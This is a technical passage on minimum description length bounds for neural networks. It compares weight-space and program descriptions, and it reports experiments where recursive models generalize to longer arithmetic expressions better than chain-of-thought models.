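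The identity also gives a simple, non-vacuous bound. If excess description length is non-negative on average, the expected gap in loss is at most the expected regret divided by m. In the example with 1,000 labels, an average regret of 320 bits would limit the expected gap to 0.32 bits per label. The bound holds on average over samples, not with high probability. It requires no code for the weights, but it does require that models trained on part of the sample do no better on new data, on average, than the final model.

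### Weight space, programs and circuits

Random weights provide another way to describe a network. Let π(h) be the probability that a network computes h when every weight is drawn from a fixed distribution. Then −log π(h) is a valid description length, and it is small if a large volume of weight space computes h. If computing h fixes only 200 bits of the weights and leaves the rest free, the description takes at most 200 bits, regardless of how many weights the network has.

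A large volume implies a short program, at least for weights of finite precision. A program can contain the architecture and the sampling rule, compute π from them, and decode a codeword for h, so the shortest program for h is at most a fixed number of bits longer than −log π(h). The converse holds only if the network can run programs. If fixing c bits of weights for each bit of a program is enough to make the network run it, then −log π(h) is at most about c times the program's length. But a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps, so it cannot run short programs that loop for a very long time.

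Comparing Turing machine programs with circuits of logic gates shows how large this effect can be. For example, a predictor might need to output 1 if a string of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A program can loop through the string and might take 200 bits to write. A circuit of two-input gates must connect to every bit, so it needs at least 999 gates, and listing the inputs of every gate takes about 22,000 bits. With m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the realizable bound is 0.014 for the program and above 1 for the circuit.

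Describing a circuit as a program adds only a fixed number of bits to its list of gates, because the program can consist of the list and a routine that evaluates it. Describing a program as a circuit can lengthen the description by an arbitrarily large factor. Codes that take advantage of repeated structure, such as the same weights at every position, reduce this difference.

### Off the training distribution

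All the bounds above assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Yang, Li and colleagues study what happens to MDL when the sources differ, using two kinds of language model. A chain-of-thought model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a new context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

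On the training distribution, the description-length bound for the chain-of-thought model is larger than the recursive model's by at most a constant factor, plus a term that shrinks like 1/m. This is because a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can read the whole text, find the part that belongs to the current subproblem and apply the recursive model's rule to it. Doing so requires a fixed number of extra layers and increases the number of parameters by a constant factor.

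The preference for short descriptions can cause errors outside the training distribution. Suppose the correct rule accepts strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data contain every string of up to four bits. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits all of them. If its description is shorter than that of the correct rule, MDL chooses it and so rejects every longer string that the correct rule accepts.

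Yang, Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for subproblems. Suppose a rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the training data contains a subproblem that the rule answers correctly in its original text but incorrectly when it appears alone. Otherwise, the same rule applied to each subproblem alone would still fit the data, contradicting the assumption that any fitting rule that reads only the subproblem is longer.

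In their experiments, six-layer transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits. The training texts have up to 595 tokens. Accuracy on new expressions, by the length of the full text relative to this limit, is as follows:

| Length relative to the limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
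| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| above 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The two models are equally accurate within the training range, as the bound would suggest. Beyond it, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy soon falls to about that of guessing one of ten digits at random. The recursive model loses accuracy mainly on the longest texts, where some of the subproblems are also longer than any in its training data.

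A labelled sample from the new distribution restores a guarantee. Zhu, Alur and Kang show that if the learner chose the model without using that sample, the description length disappears from the bound, leaving only a term of order 1/√m′, where m′ is the size of the new sample. This is the ordinary bound for a predictor chosen in advance, and it is the same whether the predictor uses a shortcut or the correct rule.
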